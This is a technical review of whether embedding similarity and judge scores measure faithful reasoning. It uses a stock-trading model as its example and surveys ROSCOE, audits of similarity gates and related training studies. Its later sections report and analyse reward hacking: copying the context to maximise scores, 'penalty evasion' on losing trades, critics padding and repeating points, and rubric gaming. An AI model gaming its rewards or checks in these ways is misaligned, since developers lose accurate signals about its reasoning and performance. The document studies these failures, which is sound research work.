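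The reward could still improve the picks without measuring faithfulness. If the better-grounded answers in a group tend to contain slightly better trades, giving those answers extra weight helps, whether or not the paragraphs influenced the choice.

### Cosine similarity mixes topic with conclusion

Scores computed from embeddings have a further problem. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, criticise researchers who take a distance between embeddings and rename it "novelty", "creativity" or "bias". They grant, for the sake of argument, an ideal encoder that keeps the property of interest in one part of the embedding and everything else in another. Here the property of interest is the conclusion, k, and the rest is the topic, t. Cosine similarity still adds the two together:

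cos = (k₁·k₂ + t₁·t₂) / (√(‖k₁‖² + ‖t₁‖²) × √(‖k₂‖² + ‖t₂‖²))

Suppose, again with invented sizes, that the conclusion part is +1 for good news and −1 for bad, and the topic part is 3. "The grain contract will lift Harbour's revenue" is then (1, 3), and "The grain contract will sink Harbour's revenue" is (−1, 3). The two sentences contradict each other, but their similarity score is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

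An equally cheerful sentence about a bank's mortgages scores much lower against the first sentence. The unrelated topic needs its own axis, so the first sentence becomes (1, 3, 0), the mortgage sentence is (1, 0, 3), and their similarity is 1/10 = 0.1. Changing the subject therefore lowers the score by 0.9, compared with 0.2 for reversing the conclusion. Reasoning that reverses the meaning of the news could still look well grounded, provided it stays on the subject.

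How serious this is depends on the relative sizes of the two parts. With a topic part of 10, the contradictory sentences would score 0.98, and with a topic part of 1 they would score 0. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) give a real example in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*. They compared two texts with a statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A near copy with the opinion reversed scored 0.87, while a statement of the same opinion in different words scored 0.82. They point out that people who agree often use similar words, so cosine similarity can rank opinions correctly on ordinary data by measuring wording, and can rank them incorrectly when similar wording doesn't reflect similar opinions.

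Li and colleagues propose a partial remedy called counterfactual neutralization. A language model rewrites the text to remove the property of interest while keeping the topic, and the researcher subtracts the neutral version's score from the original's. In the example, a neutral sentence about the grain contract is (0, 3), which scores 0.95 against (1, 3). The agreeing sentence then gets 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and the contradictory one gets 0.8 − 0.95 = −0.15, so the two scores now differ in sign. This corrects for topic, but the two trading models wrote the same text, so their corrected scores would still be the same.

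Trade-R1 is less vulnerable to this problem than a system that rewards cosine similarity directly, because it uses embeddings only to find passages, and matching by topic mostly suits that task.

### How far the impossibility proof reaches

Li and colleagues also offer a proof that unsupervised learning can't isolate a property such as the conclusion. They assume that each text is generated from hidden factors, one of which is the property, and that these factors are independent and follow the same bell curve. With two factors, such as conclusion and topic, plotting many texts by their factor values gives a round cloud of points, which looks the same after a rotation. A second account of the data, in which the factors are rotated and the process that generates text undoes the rotation, therefore produces the same texts with the same probabilities. But if the rotation is 45 degrees, the first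 factor in the second account is an equal mixture of conclusion and topic. A learner that has only the texts can't determine which account is right.

Rotating all the embeddings together leaves the angles between them unchanged, so the proof is less of a problem for cosine similarity than it might seem. For example, (1, 3) and (−1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.8 both before and after a 45-degree rotation. The proof does give reason to be cautious about reading a property off a single coordinate. The case against cosine similarity depends on the decomposition, and therefore on how large the topic part is in a given encoder, which has to be measured.

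The argument doesn't require a bell curve. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) had already proved a broader result for independent factors with any continuous distribution. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images and found no reliable way to identify the good ones without labels. But they noted that the theorem doesn't rule out success in practice if the learner has suitable assumptions built in.

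The restriction to unsupervised learning matters much more, because the encoders in use were trained with supervision. *M3-Embedding* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Trade-R1's encoder was first trained on 1.2 billion pairs of texts, such as titles and their articles. It was then trained on fewer than two million further examples, mostly questions paired with relevant passages, but also pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other.

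*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) showed that, under some added assumptions, training on pairs can overcome the limitation in the proof. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proved that training on pairs can recover what the two members share and discard what varies between them. The theorem assumes smoothly varying factors and the experiments used images, so the result is only a guide to text. It suggests that an encoder isolates whatever its training pairs hold fixed.

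A question about how the grain contract will affect Harbour shares its topic with an answer whether the answer says revenue will rise or fall, so training on such pairs teaches an encoder to match topics. A headline and its article usually agree in their conclusions too, but if the mismatched texts are about other subjects, the encoder can tell matching from mismatched texts by topic alone. So although the proof does not apply to Trade-R1's encoder, the encoder is not guaranteed to represent conclusions well.

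Better training examples can help. Blair and colleagues trained encoders on sets of three statements: an original, the same opinion in new words, and a near copy with the opposite opinion. They proved that on such data a scorer does better by giving less weight to everything except the opinion. One encoder's accuracy on this kind of test rose from 48.3 to 80.0 per cent. This tuning may also have a drawback, since *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) reports that encoders tuned to detect which side a text takes probably became worse at representing its topic. The invented sizes show why. Raising the conclusion part from 1 to 3 lowers the similarity of the contradictory sentences about Harbour from 0.8 to 0, but it also raises the similarity of the two cheerful sentences about grain and mortgages from 0.1 to 0.5.

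### Checking a score against behaviour

Li and colleagues want researchers to keep using such scores but to test them. Under their Construct Validity Protocol, a researcher defines the property, lists what a score might confuse with it, designs the score to exclude those confounders, and publishes evidence that the score is stable and adds something beyond them. Li and colleagues coded 17 influential papers that propose measures of social concepts, and judged that none had fully shown its measure to be distinct from confounders such as topic and style.

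Their worked example scores online comments for gratitude. Topic features derived from word counts explained 78 per cent of the variation in the score. Combined with length and style features, they predicted human labels nearly as well without the score as with it. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random grateful comment ranks above a random comment that isn't grateful, was 0.966 without the score and 0.983 with it. The example is a slightly unfair test of the score, since word counts will pick up "thanks", which surely reflects gratitude rather than topic.

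To apply the protocol to faithfulness, a developer would need a label for each transcript that doesn't depend on reading it, such as whether the pick changed when somebody replaced the paragraph. The developer would then test whether s predicts that label better than the length of the reasoning or the amount of text copied from the briefing does. On the sixty ordinary mornings, s cannot predict it any better, by construction.

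In a real collection of models, a high similarity score might be some evidence of what caused a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a developer's models base their decisions on the news and half decide by habit. The news-using models score above 0.9 on 90 per cent of their transcripts, while the habit models write more carelessly and do so on 45 per cent. A score above 0.9 then raises the odds that a transcript came from a news-using model from even to two to one. This is useful evidence, but only for that mix of models. If the habit models learn to write as well as the others, the odds return to even. Li and colleagues make the related point that a toxicity classifier can agree with human raters because both wrongly mark African American English as toxic.

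Some faults do show in the text. An invented figure isn't grounded, whatever happened inside the model, and an argument for Calder can't fully explain an order for Harbour. Screening for such faults will catch real problems, but the habit model will pass.

A test of what caused a decision can also use a similarity score. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) changes a step in a model's reasoning so that it contradicts the original, lets the model continue, and computes 1 − S, where S is the similarity between the old and new answers. The evidence about causes comes from the edit, and the score only measures how much the answer changed. Khanzadeh used a judge model to score similarity. Cosine similarity would be risky because it could rate "buy Harbour" and "sell Harbour" as similar when they only share a topic. Stock picks don't need a similarity score, since a program can check whether the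 chosen share changed.

Such a test covers only the changes someone tries. Editing the fuel price, for example, won't reveal that a footer about the manager's own shares influenced the choice. The guarantees that Khanzadeh and colleagues derive are limited in the same way, since they apply only to a specified set of interventions. They also require the true model to be among the candidates.

A developer can easily run a language model again on an altered briefing, whereas nobody can replay a human trader's morning with different news. When the model samples its answers at random, there is some dispute over whether a fresh run counts as what the model would have said on that occasion, or whether the random draws have to stay the same. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that a fresh run is enough, and that repeating it gives the spread of possible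 answers. A developer could take thirty picks from the original briefing and thirty from the reversed one, and compare how often the model picks Harbour. This requires access to the model but no knowledge of its internals, so a client or regulator who receives only the transcripts can't do it.

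## Tests of whether embedding similarity tracks meaning

Two texts on the same topic can have high cosine similarity even when their conclusions differ. The size of this effect depends on the encoder, so researchers have to measure it. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced 18 automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning. One of them, Faithfulness-Step, averages cosine similarities between the reasoning and the context.

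### ROSCOE's faithfulness score

To compute it, a program splits the reasoning into N steps and the context into sentences, and an encoder turns each step h and each sentence s into an embedding. The program finds the context sentence closest to each step, rescales their cosine to run from 0 to 1, and averages over the steps:

align(hᵢ) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2

Faithfulness-Step = [align(h₁) + … + align(h_N)] / N

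If the Harbour paragraph had two steps whose best matches in the briefing had cosines of 0.9 and 0.7, the alignments would be 0.95 and 0.85, and the score would be 0.90. In the earlier example with invented embeddings, "The grain contract will sink Harbour's revenue" had a cosine of 0.8 with the sentence it contradicts, which gives an alignment of 0.9. A step with a cosine of 0 with every sentence in the briefing would still get an alignment of 0.5.

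Each step needs only one good match, so Faithfulness-Step doesn't fall when the reasoning ignores an inconvenient item, such as the detained ships. A companion score, Informativeness-Step, also compares each context sentence with its nearest step, so omissions can lower it. Faithfulness-Step treats the final answer as the last step and doesn't measure whether it follows from the others.

Golovneva and colleagues write that the alignment "explicitly measures the grounding of the step-wise reasoning", which fairly describes the formula's purpose. But the name "faithfulness" is still in use. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) lists the score under that name and explains that higher values indicate better grounding in the context.

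To test whether the scores detect errors, Golovneva and colleagues first damaged correct chains of reasoning, for example by negating a step or adding hallucinated content. They measured success with Somers' D, which is the share of all pairs of one sound and one damaged chain that the score ranks correctly, minus the share it ranks wrongly. Zero is chance and 1 is perfect. Because each chain is either sound or damaged, D = 2 × AUROC − 1, so a D of 0.5 is an AUROC of 0.75.

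The table gives D for Faithfulness-Step on the five data sets that included both kinds of damage. MPNet and SimCSE are general-purpose encoders, and the last column shows SimCSE after the team trained it further on reasoning.

| Data set | Hallucination, MPNet | Negation, MPNet | Negation, SimCSE | Negation, SimCSE trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (deduction) | 0.786 | 0.098 | 0.358 | 0.538 |
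| ProofWriter (logic) | 0.771 | 0.233 | 0.481 | 0.726 |
| EQASC (common sense) | 0.785 | 0.084 | 0.308 | 0.907 |
| MATH | 0.362 | 0.025 | 0.142 | 0.614 |
| AQUA (arithmetic) | 0.152 | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.826 |

With MPNet, the score detected hallucinated content well in the three verbal data sets but barely detected negation. Its value of 0.098 on EntailmentBank corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55. We would expect this pattern if the topic part of the embedding were much larger than the conclusion part.

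Further training helped a great deal, so this insensitivity isn't a fixed property of embeddings. But the training taught SimCSE to push each context away from deliberately damaged reasoning, and the test contained the same sort of artificial error. The training also lowered the encoder's D for hallucinated content on EntailmentBank from 0.777 to 0.392.

### Human labels and later evaluations

A harder test used reasoning that language models had written. Five expert annotators marked its errors and rated its overall quality. The table shows the correlations between Faithfulness-Step, with the further-trained encoder, and three of their judgements on five sets of questions. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

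| Judgement | DROP | GSM8K | e-SNLI | CosmosQA | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 0.496* | 0.014 | 0.096 | 0.149 | 0.189 |
| Logical errors | 0.278 | −0.024 | −0.293* | −0.019 | −0.115 |
| Overall quality | 0.096 | 0.012 | 0.236* | 0.089 | 0.157* |

The result for factual errors on DROP, a set of questions about passages of text, is fairly good, but most of the other results are close to zero. On e-SNLI, chains with logical errors tended to score higher than chains without them. On DROP, chains that the annotators had marked as redundant also tended to score higher than those they had not (D = −0.566), presumably because redundant steps repeat the context.

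These figures look worse than the ones in the body of the paper, where the family of scores that includes Faithfulness-Step reaches between 0.337 and 0.578. Those are the highest correlations that any score in the family achieved with any type of error, and on four of the five sets the highest came from a repetition score. They are reasonable evidence for the suite, since different scores are meant to catch different faults, but little evidence for Faithfulness-Step itself.

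Even a strong correlation would have validated the score only as a measure of grounding, because the annotators saw only the context and the reasoning. They would have found nothing to mark in the habit model's reasoning.

Golovneva and colleagues also found that the scores vary between data sets, so a developer can't reuse a cut-off from one kind of text on another. For one of the similarity scores, a cut-off of about 0.95 separated clean from repetitive chains on EntailmentBank, but almost every chain in EQASC, including the undamaged ones, would have failed it.

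Later evaluations have mostly been unfavorable to ROSCOE. *ReCEval* (2023), a rival set of measures, was better at detecting incorrect steps, while ROSCOE was better at detecting repetition, which was rare. In *SocREval* (2023), GPT-4 acting as a judge agreed with human ratings better than ROSCOE did on average, when neither had a reference solution. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) applied Faithfulness-Step to three versions of a Qwen model answering mainly medical questions: the base model, one fine-tuned on examples and one trained by reinforcement learning. All three averaged 0.781, although the study's measures of the knowledge in the reasoning and the information added by each step did distinguish them. Faithfulness-Step was therefore not much use for comparing these models, though they may have been equally well grounded.

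### Rewarding similarity to a tutor's explanation

Cosine similarity can still be a useful training signal if what the developer wants is a good explanation. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained a model with eight billion parameters on the entrance examination for Italian medical schools, where a tutor had written an explanation for every question. Their reward compares the model's explanation with the tutor's:

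R = 4 × [cos(model, tutor) − cos(model, average)]

Here "average" is the mean embedding of random texts from the data set. The researchers subtract the explanation's cosine with this average because explanations tend to have high cosines with one another, even on different topics. If the model's explanation scores 0.85 against the tutor's and 0.65 against the average, the reward is 4 × 0.20 = 0.8. The subtraction removes similarity common to all examination answers, but not similarity that comes from sharing the question's topic. An explanation of osmosis with water flowing out of the cell instead of in would still earn most of the reward because it is about the right topic.

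The model could earn three more points, one each for a correct answer, the right layout and a non-empty chain of thought, whatever its content. The similarity reward applied only to the explanation written for the student.

Three judge models then compared explanations from differently trained versions, without knowing which version had written each one. Pappone and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players from the results of their games.

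| Training reward | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the tutor | 1554 |
| Similarity plus word overlap | 1542 |
| Word overlap only | 1507 |
| Rating by a judge model | 1481 |
| Baseline model | 1467 |

The 47-point gap between similarity and word overlap means, by the usual Elo formula, that judges would prefer the similarity-trained model about 57 per cent of the time. This is a modest but useful gain from a small encoder that costs far less to run than a judge. On a separate set of reasoning questions, the models trained on similarity, word overlap and a judge's ratings were almost equally accurate, at 0.581, 0.580 and 0.580, compared with 0.465 for the baseline. The choice of reward seems to have affected the quality of the model's explanations but not its accuracy.

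Pappone and colleagues say that their method "significantly improves explanation faithfulness and clarity". The results support the claim about clarity, at least as judged by other language models. The judges' criteria were logical soundness, clarity, completeness and focus, which together come close to a definition of plausibility. None of the reported outcomes shows whether an explanation reflects what led the model to its answer. The similarity reward doesn't encourage faithfulness, because the tutor's explanation is the same however the model reached its answer. The researchers do warn that a model could game the reward, and that the reward is only as good as the encoder and the tutors' texts.

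### What encoders do with "not"

Several papers report small examples of cosine similarity failing on negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) changes "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars. The cosine between the two versions is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 when one of them is also negated. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) compared a reference answer with several other sentences and found that the reference answer's negation was the second most similar, after the model's conclusion. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) treats cosine similarity as a supplementary measure because "the model is effective" and "the model is ineffective" can have very similar embeddings.

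*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes the problem to the common definition of similarity. On the rating scale it discusses, 0 means that two texts are on different topics. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are both about the colour of a horse, so they are similar by that definition.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that encoders in models that match pictures with captions represent negation in a consistent way. Subtracting the embedding of "X" from the embedding of "not X" left a difference about 31 per cent as long as the embedding itself, and the difference pointed in a similar direction for different concepts. However, cosine similarity is only slightly reduced by this difference. If two embeddings have the same length and the difference between them is 31 per cent of that length, their cosine is 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95.

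### Why a reversal looks closer than a paraphrase

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) is the most thorough test of the problem. It audits automatic checks in software built around language models, which compare two texts by cosine similarity and act when the score crosses a fixed threshold. Such checks determine whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing, whether an answer is correct, or whether a document duplicates another. They rely on the same assumption as Faithfulness-Step, that a high cosine similarity means two texts agree, although they don't score reasoning.

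Frias argues that people's writing habits undermine this assumption. A writer usually reverses an instruction by changing or adding a word, while restating it in fresh words means replacing nearly all of them. For example, "Buy Harbour shares if the grain contract is signed" and its reversal, "Sell Harbour shares if the grain contract is signed", contain ten different words and share eight of them, an overlap of 0.8. A faithful restatement, "Once the cargo deal closes, purchase stock in the shipping line", shares only "the" with the original, one word out of eighteen, or about 0.06. In the audit's texts, a typical reversal had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and a full restatement had about 0.06.

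A score that mostly follows wording will therefore rank typical reversals above typical restatements. Frias reproduced this pattern with nine encoder configurations on two tasks, comparing closely worded reversals with freely worded agreements. In 13 of the 18 combinations, the AUROC for recognising agreement was exactly 0, so every reversal scored higher than every agreement. In the other five, it was 0.04 or less.

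Those results make encoders look worse than they are, because the comparison changes wording and meaning together. The audit's main experiment separates them with a 2 × 2 design. Each original instruction has four kinds of variant, which keep or reverse the decision in wording that is close to the original or distant from it. Frias used short instructions about software and clinical work, but the Harbour instruction illustrates the design.

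| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Buy Harbour stock if the grain contract is signed | Once the cargo deal closes, purchase stock in the shipping line |
| Opposite decision | Sell Harbour shares if the grain contract is signed | Once the cargo deal closes, dispose of any stake in the shipping line |

The wording is about equally close in the two rows of a column, so comparing them tests whether the score responds to the decision. Comparing the two columns within a row tests whether it responds to wording. The test used ten original instructions for each task and 80 pairs in all. Frias balanced the word overlap before running any encoder on the pairs.

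All nine configurations responded strongly to wording, with AUROCs from 0.975 to 1. Their AUROCs for the decision ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with medians of 0.740 and 0.728 on the two tasks, so most encoders picked up something about the decision when wording no longer revealed the answer. The configuration used in a working product scored 0.535 and 0.440, no better than guessing.

The strongest encoders did better still on the hardest comparison, between a complete reversal and a paraphrase that each shared about 72 per cent of its words with the original. An encoder from the bge family, which includes Trade-R1's encoder BGE-M3, scored 0.900 on one task and 0.790 on the other, and mxbai scored 0.895 and 0.820. These scores are good for a measure said to be unable to represent negation, but they are imprecise because each cell had only ten pairs. The 95 per cent interval around the 0.900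 runs from 0.73 to 1.

Frias at first concluded the opposite. In an early comparison, restatements moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversals in all 180 cases, and this was briefly a headline claim. A review of the audit's own claims then found that the restatements also shared far less wording with the originals. When overlap was held constant, reversals moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. Any test of a similarity score on naturally written examples risks the same error.

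### A deployed check, and attempts to repair it

Real inputs aren't matched for word overlap, however, so a good result at matched overlap doesn't show that a check already in use works. Frias tested a check in a working system that was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction had drifted from the original. It flagged rewrites whose cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60, and it caught none of the 56 that broke the meaning. One of these changed an instruction about patients with chest tightness from "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", and scored 0.9608.

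The threshold was part of the problem. All 56 harmful rewrites scored at least 0.832, and the check passed them along with all 15 harmless ones. But a better threshold would hardly have helped. Even with the threshold tuned on the test data itself, balanced accuracy, which averages the share of harmful rewrites caught and the share of harmless ones passed, never exceeded 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

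The check's encoder came close to chance on negated instructions, with AUROCs of 0.433 and 0.442 on two sets of texts. It did worse on changed quantities and units (0.160 and 0.067) and on instructions weakened from "must" to "should" (0 and 0.125), where it usually ranked the damaged version above a harmless rewrite in similarity to the original. This matters for financial reasoning, where the meaning often depends on figures and on single words such as "beat" and "missed". A model that copies the item about marine fuel but writes 40 per cent instead of 4 could score higher than one that reports the fall correctly in its own words.

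Frias tried three repairs:

- Replacing the encoder with mxbai, one of the two that had done best at matched overlap, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.485 on the project's own texts and 0.433 on texts from a separate writing session.
- Adding word overlap to the decision, so that the check could allow for it, gave 0.750 on the project's own texts but 0.533 on the separate ones.
- Using a model trained to recognise when one sentence follows from or contradicts another gave an AUROC of 0.831 on the project's own texts and 0.533 on the separate ones.

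Frias had predicted that adding word overlap would work. It failed because the relationship between wording and meaning varied from writer to writer, so a correction that suited one writer's habits didn't help with another's. Harmless rewrites in the project's own texts had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 with their originals, while those in the separate texts ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. A team that had tested the correction only on its own examples would have adopted it with some confidence.

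The third failure is less certain. Contradiction models may work well on some kinds of text. ROSCOE includes a score built on a similar model, and when Golovneva and colleagues tested it, it detected negated steps with a D of 0.860 on EntailmentBank but only 0.215 on MATH. The audit's separate texts also contained just 30 harmful and 10 harmless rewrites, and the interval around the 0.533 runs from 0.36 to 0.71.

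The audit is small in other ways too. One annotator labelled the pairs, one language model generated most of the material in the style of a single project, and the "separate" author was another session of a language model, not another person. Frias examined only one complete system. The exact figures may therefore not carry over to long financial reasoning, but the 0.9608 and the 0 out of 56 still show that a check of this kind can fail completely in use without anyone noticing. Frias also read four test suites for such checks and found no case in which two texts shared their wording but disagreed.

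### When similarity does track reasoning

The best evidence in favour of embeddings comes from mathematics. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes EVOL-RL, a method for training a model on problems without giving it the answers. The model writes many solutions to each problem, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Rewarding only that answer makes the solutions increasingly alike, so EVOL-RL gives extra reward to solutions whose embeddings are further from the others. The extra reward makes sense only if a distant embedding means a different line of reasoning.

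Zhou and colleagues tested whether embedding similarity tracks mathematical approach, using 60 competition problems with 64 solutions each. They had DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from a different family than the encoder, label whether pairs of solutions used the same approach. Its labels agreed with the cosine ranking on 83.9 per cent of the pairs. It labelled 77.2 per cent of high-similarity pairs as using the same approach and 90.6 per cent of low-similarity pairs as using different approaches.

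The pairs came only from the top and bottom thirds of the similarity range. This left out the middle third, where the scores are most ambiguous, so agreement over all pairs would probably be lower. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that the encoder rarely gives two distinct solutions a high similarity score, but this doesn't quite follow from their results. If the two groups were the same size, about a fifth of the pairs that the judge called different were in the high-similarity group.

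A second test is more directly relevant to paraphrase. DeepSeek-V3.2 reworded 300 solutions while keeping every step, and the reworded versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.834 with their originals, compared with 0.681 for other solutions to the same problem. On average, then, rewording a solution changed its embedding less than replacing it with another solution. The extra reward also improved performance. A model trained with it on one set of problems solved 43.2 per cent of a harder set within 16 attempts, compared with 27.0 per cent without it. With an encoder from OpenAI, the figure was 39.7 per cent.

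These results are consistent with the audit, because an embedding can recognise an approach much more easily than a reversed conclusion. A geometric solution and an algebraic one differ in vocabulary and objects throughout, often over thousands of tokens, whereas a reversed conclusion may differ in one word. Agreement with the judge rose from 75.0 per cent on the shortest solutions to 92.2 per cent on the longest, since a longer solution gives the encoder more signs of its method. But a longer text is also more likely to obscure a single changed word, as *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* points out.

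Suppose two solutions follow the same method, but one drops a minus sign and reaches the wrong answer. The judge in EVOL-RL should classify them as sharing an approach, so a high cosine similarity between their embeddings would be correct. If one were the context and the other a model's account of it, the same high similarity would hide the sign difference that makes the account wrong.

Neither ROSCOE's annotations nor the tests by Pappone, Frias and Zhou compare similarity with what happens to a model's decision when someone changes its reasoning, and none of them uses financial text. For that comparison, the audit's design suggests matching transcripts whose picks changed with transcripts whose picks didn't, so that both groups take about as much wording from the briefing. Otherwise, one group might copy more than the other, and that difference alone could make the score look like a good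 measure of faithfulness, or an inverted one.

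## What happens when models are trained to raise the score

The people and models that wrote the texts in those tests were not rewarded for high scores. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earns a high score more common, so a weakness in the score that rarely matters in ordinary writing can spread through everything a model writes. We can tell from the formulas which weaknesses training would reward, but we have to train a model to find out whether it learns to exploit them.

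### What the formulas reward

ROSCOE's Faithfulness-Step compares each step of the reasoning with the closest sentence in the context. If the model copies a sentence from the briefing word for word, the two embeddings are identical, so their cosine is 1 and the step's alignment is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. If every step is a copy, the average is also 1, the highest possible score. The score doesn't depend on which sentences the model copies or what it then decides, so a model could copy the item about Calder Bank's missed profit forecast ten times, decide to buy Calder, and still score 1.

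If the program also counts the final answer as a step, the copying model's score drops very little. Say "Buy Calder" has a cosine of 0.4 with its closest sentence, which gives an alignment of 0.7. With nine copied sentences before it, the average is 9.7/10 = 0.97, and more copying brings it closer to 1. ROSCOE's companion score for omissions wouldn't help, since a model that copies the whole briefing omits nothing.

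Reasoning scores lower than copying. Suppose the model copies the briefing's items on the grain contract and the fuel price, then adds that cheaper fuel will widen Harbour's margin, an inference the briefing doesn't contain. If the inference's best cosine is 0.7, its alignment is 0.85, and the paragraph scores (1 + 1 + 0.85)/3 = 0.95. Deleting the inference would raise the score to 1, although it is the only sentence that connects the news with the pick.

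GRPO divides by the spread of scores within the group, so even a gap of 0.05 can matter. If four paragraphs score 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, the pure copy gets an advantage of +1.41. The best answer in the earlier GRPO example also got +1.41, though the scores there ranged from 0.2 to 0.6.

All this is inferred from the formula, not from an observed case. Golovneva and colleagues designed the score for evaluation. A developer who wanted to train on it could subtract points for copied phrases, but a lightly reworded copy would probably still keep most of its score, given how closely the encoders in Frias's audit followed wording. A model can copy the comparison text only if it can see it. Pappone and colleagues' reward doesn't have this weakness, because the model had to match a tutor's text without seeing it.

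Copying works less well against Trade-R1's judge, because one of the judge's three ratings covers whether the decision follows from the reasoning. But a higher score always increases the asymmetric reward, on gains and losses alike, no matter how the model achieved that score. So the news model and the habit model from the earlier example get the same reward for the same paragraph, although only one of them used its reasoning to choose.

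Better writing alone can raise the score a lot. Suppose the habit model's first draft gets 0.4 on all three ratings. A rewrite that cites real items and uses them to argue for Harbour could raise the first two ratings to 1.0. Even if the third stays at 0.4, s rises to (1 + 1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.8. The reward for a gain of 5 then rises from 4.5 to 6.5, even though the model still picks Harbour out of habit.

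A model could earn the same increase by starting to base its choices on the news it reads. The reward is the same for either change, so the result depends on which one appears in the model's sampled answers. Better paragraphs seem likely to appear more often than a better method of choosing, but we can't tell from the formula.

### When bad reasoning reduced the cost of a loss

Sun and colleagues tested whether Trade-R1 needed separate rules for gains and losses by training a version with the simpler reward R = r × s, where r is the return and s is the reasoning score. On a gain of 5, reasoning that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 4.5 and reasoning that scores 0.4 gets 2, so better reasoning gets the higher reward. On a loss of 5, the rewards are −4.5 and −2, so worse reasoning gets the higher reward, and a score of 0 would cancel the loss.

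The trained model's reasoning scored an average of 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones, and the model hallucinated more on the losing trades. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to lower its score to reduce its losses, a behavior they call "penalty evasion".

The incentive exists, but the two averages don't show that the model responded to it this way. The model writes its reasoning ten days before the result is known, so to evade the penalty it would have to recognise trades likely to lose and argue less well for them. Another explanation is that weak picks came with weak reasoning, as the score's designers hoped. Comparing gains and losses for the untrained model would help distinguish the two explanations, but Sun and colleagues don't report that comparison.

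The low level of both averages is better evidence that the reward failed. On Chinese shares, the untrained model averaged 0.897. GRPO's arithmetic suggests why the simpler reward would do so little to protect the reasoning. If all eight answers in a group pick Harbour and share the same r, comparing them within the group cancels the size of r and leaves only its sign:

- after a gain, each answer's result is (s − s̄)/σ
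- after a loss, it is −(s − s̄)/σ

Here s̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If Harbour makes money on 55 per cent of the training days and loses it on 45 per cent, the pushes towards better and worse reasoning nearly cancel, leaving a net push towards better reasoning of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 of its full strength.

The asymmetric reward gives (s − s̄)/σ after both gains and losses, because it multiplies r by 2 − s after a loss, and the minus sign reverses the effect of a negative r. Training then pushes towards a higher score at full strength every day. The model trained this way had an average score of 0.966 on losing trades, so the change did what Sun and colleagues wanted. But the incentive to write a better paragraph for a pick made out of habit remains, and in a group where every answer picks Harbour, it is ten times as strong as under r × s.

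### Critics that padded and repeated themselves

More direct reports of gaming come from work on critics, which are models that read two answers to a question, write critiques of them and choose the better one. Developers usually reward a critic for agreeing with a human's choice. With only two options, a critic can easily choose correctly for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were accompanied by flawed critiques.

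They therefore added a reward for critiques that resembled a human-written one. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, extracted the main points of both critiques and measured their overlap. This overlap is a similarity score in the broad sense, but it doesn't use embeddings.

At first, Wang and colleagues measured recall, the share of the human's points that the critic also made. Suppose the human made two points. A critic that makes three and matches one of the human's has a recall of 0.5, while a critic that makes twenty and happens to cover both has a recall of 1. The critics learned to make too many points, and their training reward rose while their performance on benchmarks fell.

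The researchers then switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the critic's points that match one of the human's:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The critic that makes twenty points has a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18, while the critic that makes three has a precision of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.4, so padding no longer helps. But when training continued longer, the critics began to repeat identical points. Their responses became very long, and the similarity reward rose while they chose the better answer less often.

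Repetition can raise F1 if the judge counts every repeat as a match. Suppose the critic with one match and two misses repeats the match eight more times. Nine of its eleven points now match, so its precision rises to 0.82 and its F1 to 0.62. Wang and colleagues gave the similarity reward to any critique with an F1 above 0.5, so repetition alone would earn it in this example. They then instructed the judge to check for repeated arguments first. They give no figures for either episode, so it isn't clear how many runs were affected or how quickly the problem appeared.

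The 2026 paper *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* documents a similar problem with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. It distinguishes a judge that applies the rubric badly from a rubric that leaves out something important. In medical and scientific tasks, models trained with a weak judge made large gains that stronger judges using the same rubric didn't confirm. The weak judge gave credit for partly met criteria, for content that was only implied, and for text that was merely on the right topic, which cosine similarity also rewards.

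Stronger judges reduced these errors but didn't make up for what the rubric left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had improved mainly in completeness and in including the items on the list, but had become less accurate, concise and relevant. A score that rewards reasoning for mentioning the right news could likewise lead to reasoning that includes more items from the briefing but makes a weaker argument.

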